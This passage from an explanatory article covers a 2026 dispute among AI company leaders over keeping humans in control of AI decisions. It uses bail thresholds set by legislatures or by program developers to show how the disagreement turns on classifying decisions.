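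He also accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with him about the slogans. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei's post did not address his earlier remarks.

The stated positions are closer than they seem in the argument. Altman had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", and all these companies sell AI that does more and more work by itself. Amodei's earlier remarks are compatible with his reply if "life-critical" decisions count as tasks, so the disagreement is about how to classify decisions.

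That is hard to settle for bail, for example, because each ruling is a specific task, but choosing the threshold for bail is a decision about how the state treats people. A legislature could debate and set the threshold, then let a program apply it. Elected legislators would then have chosen the values, even though no judge had the final say in individual cases. If the program's developer set the threshold instead, a judge with the final say in every case might never learn what it was.
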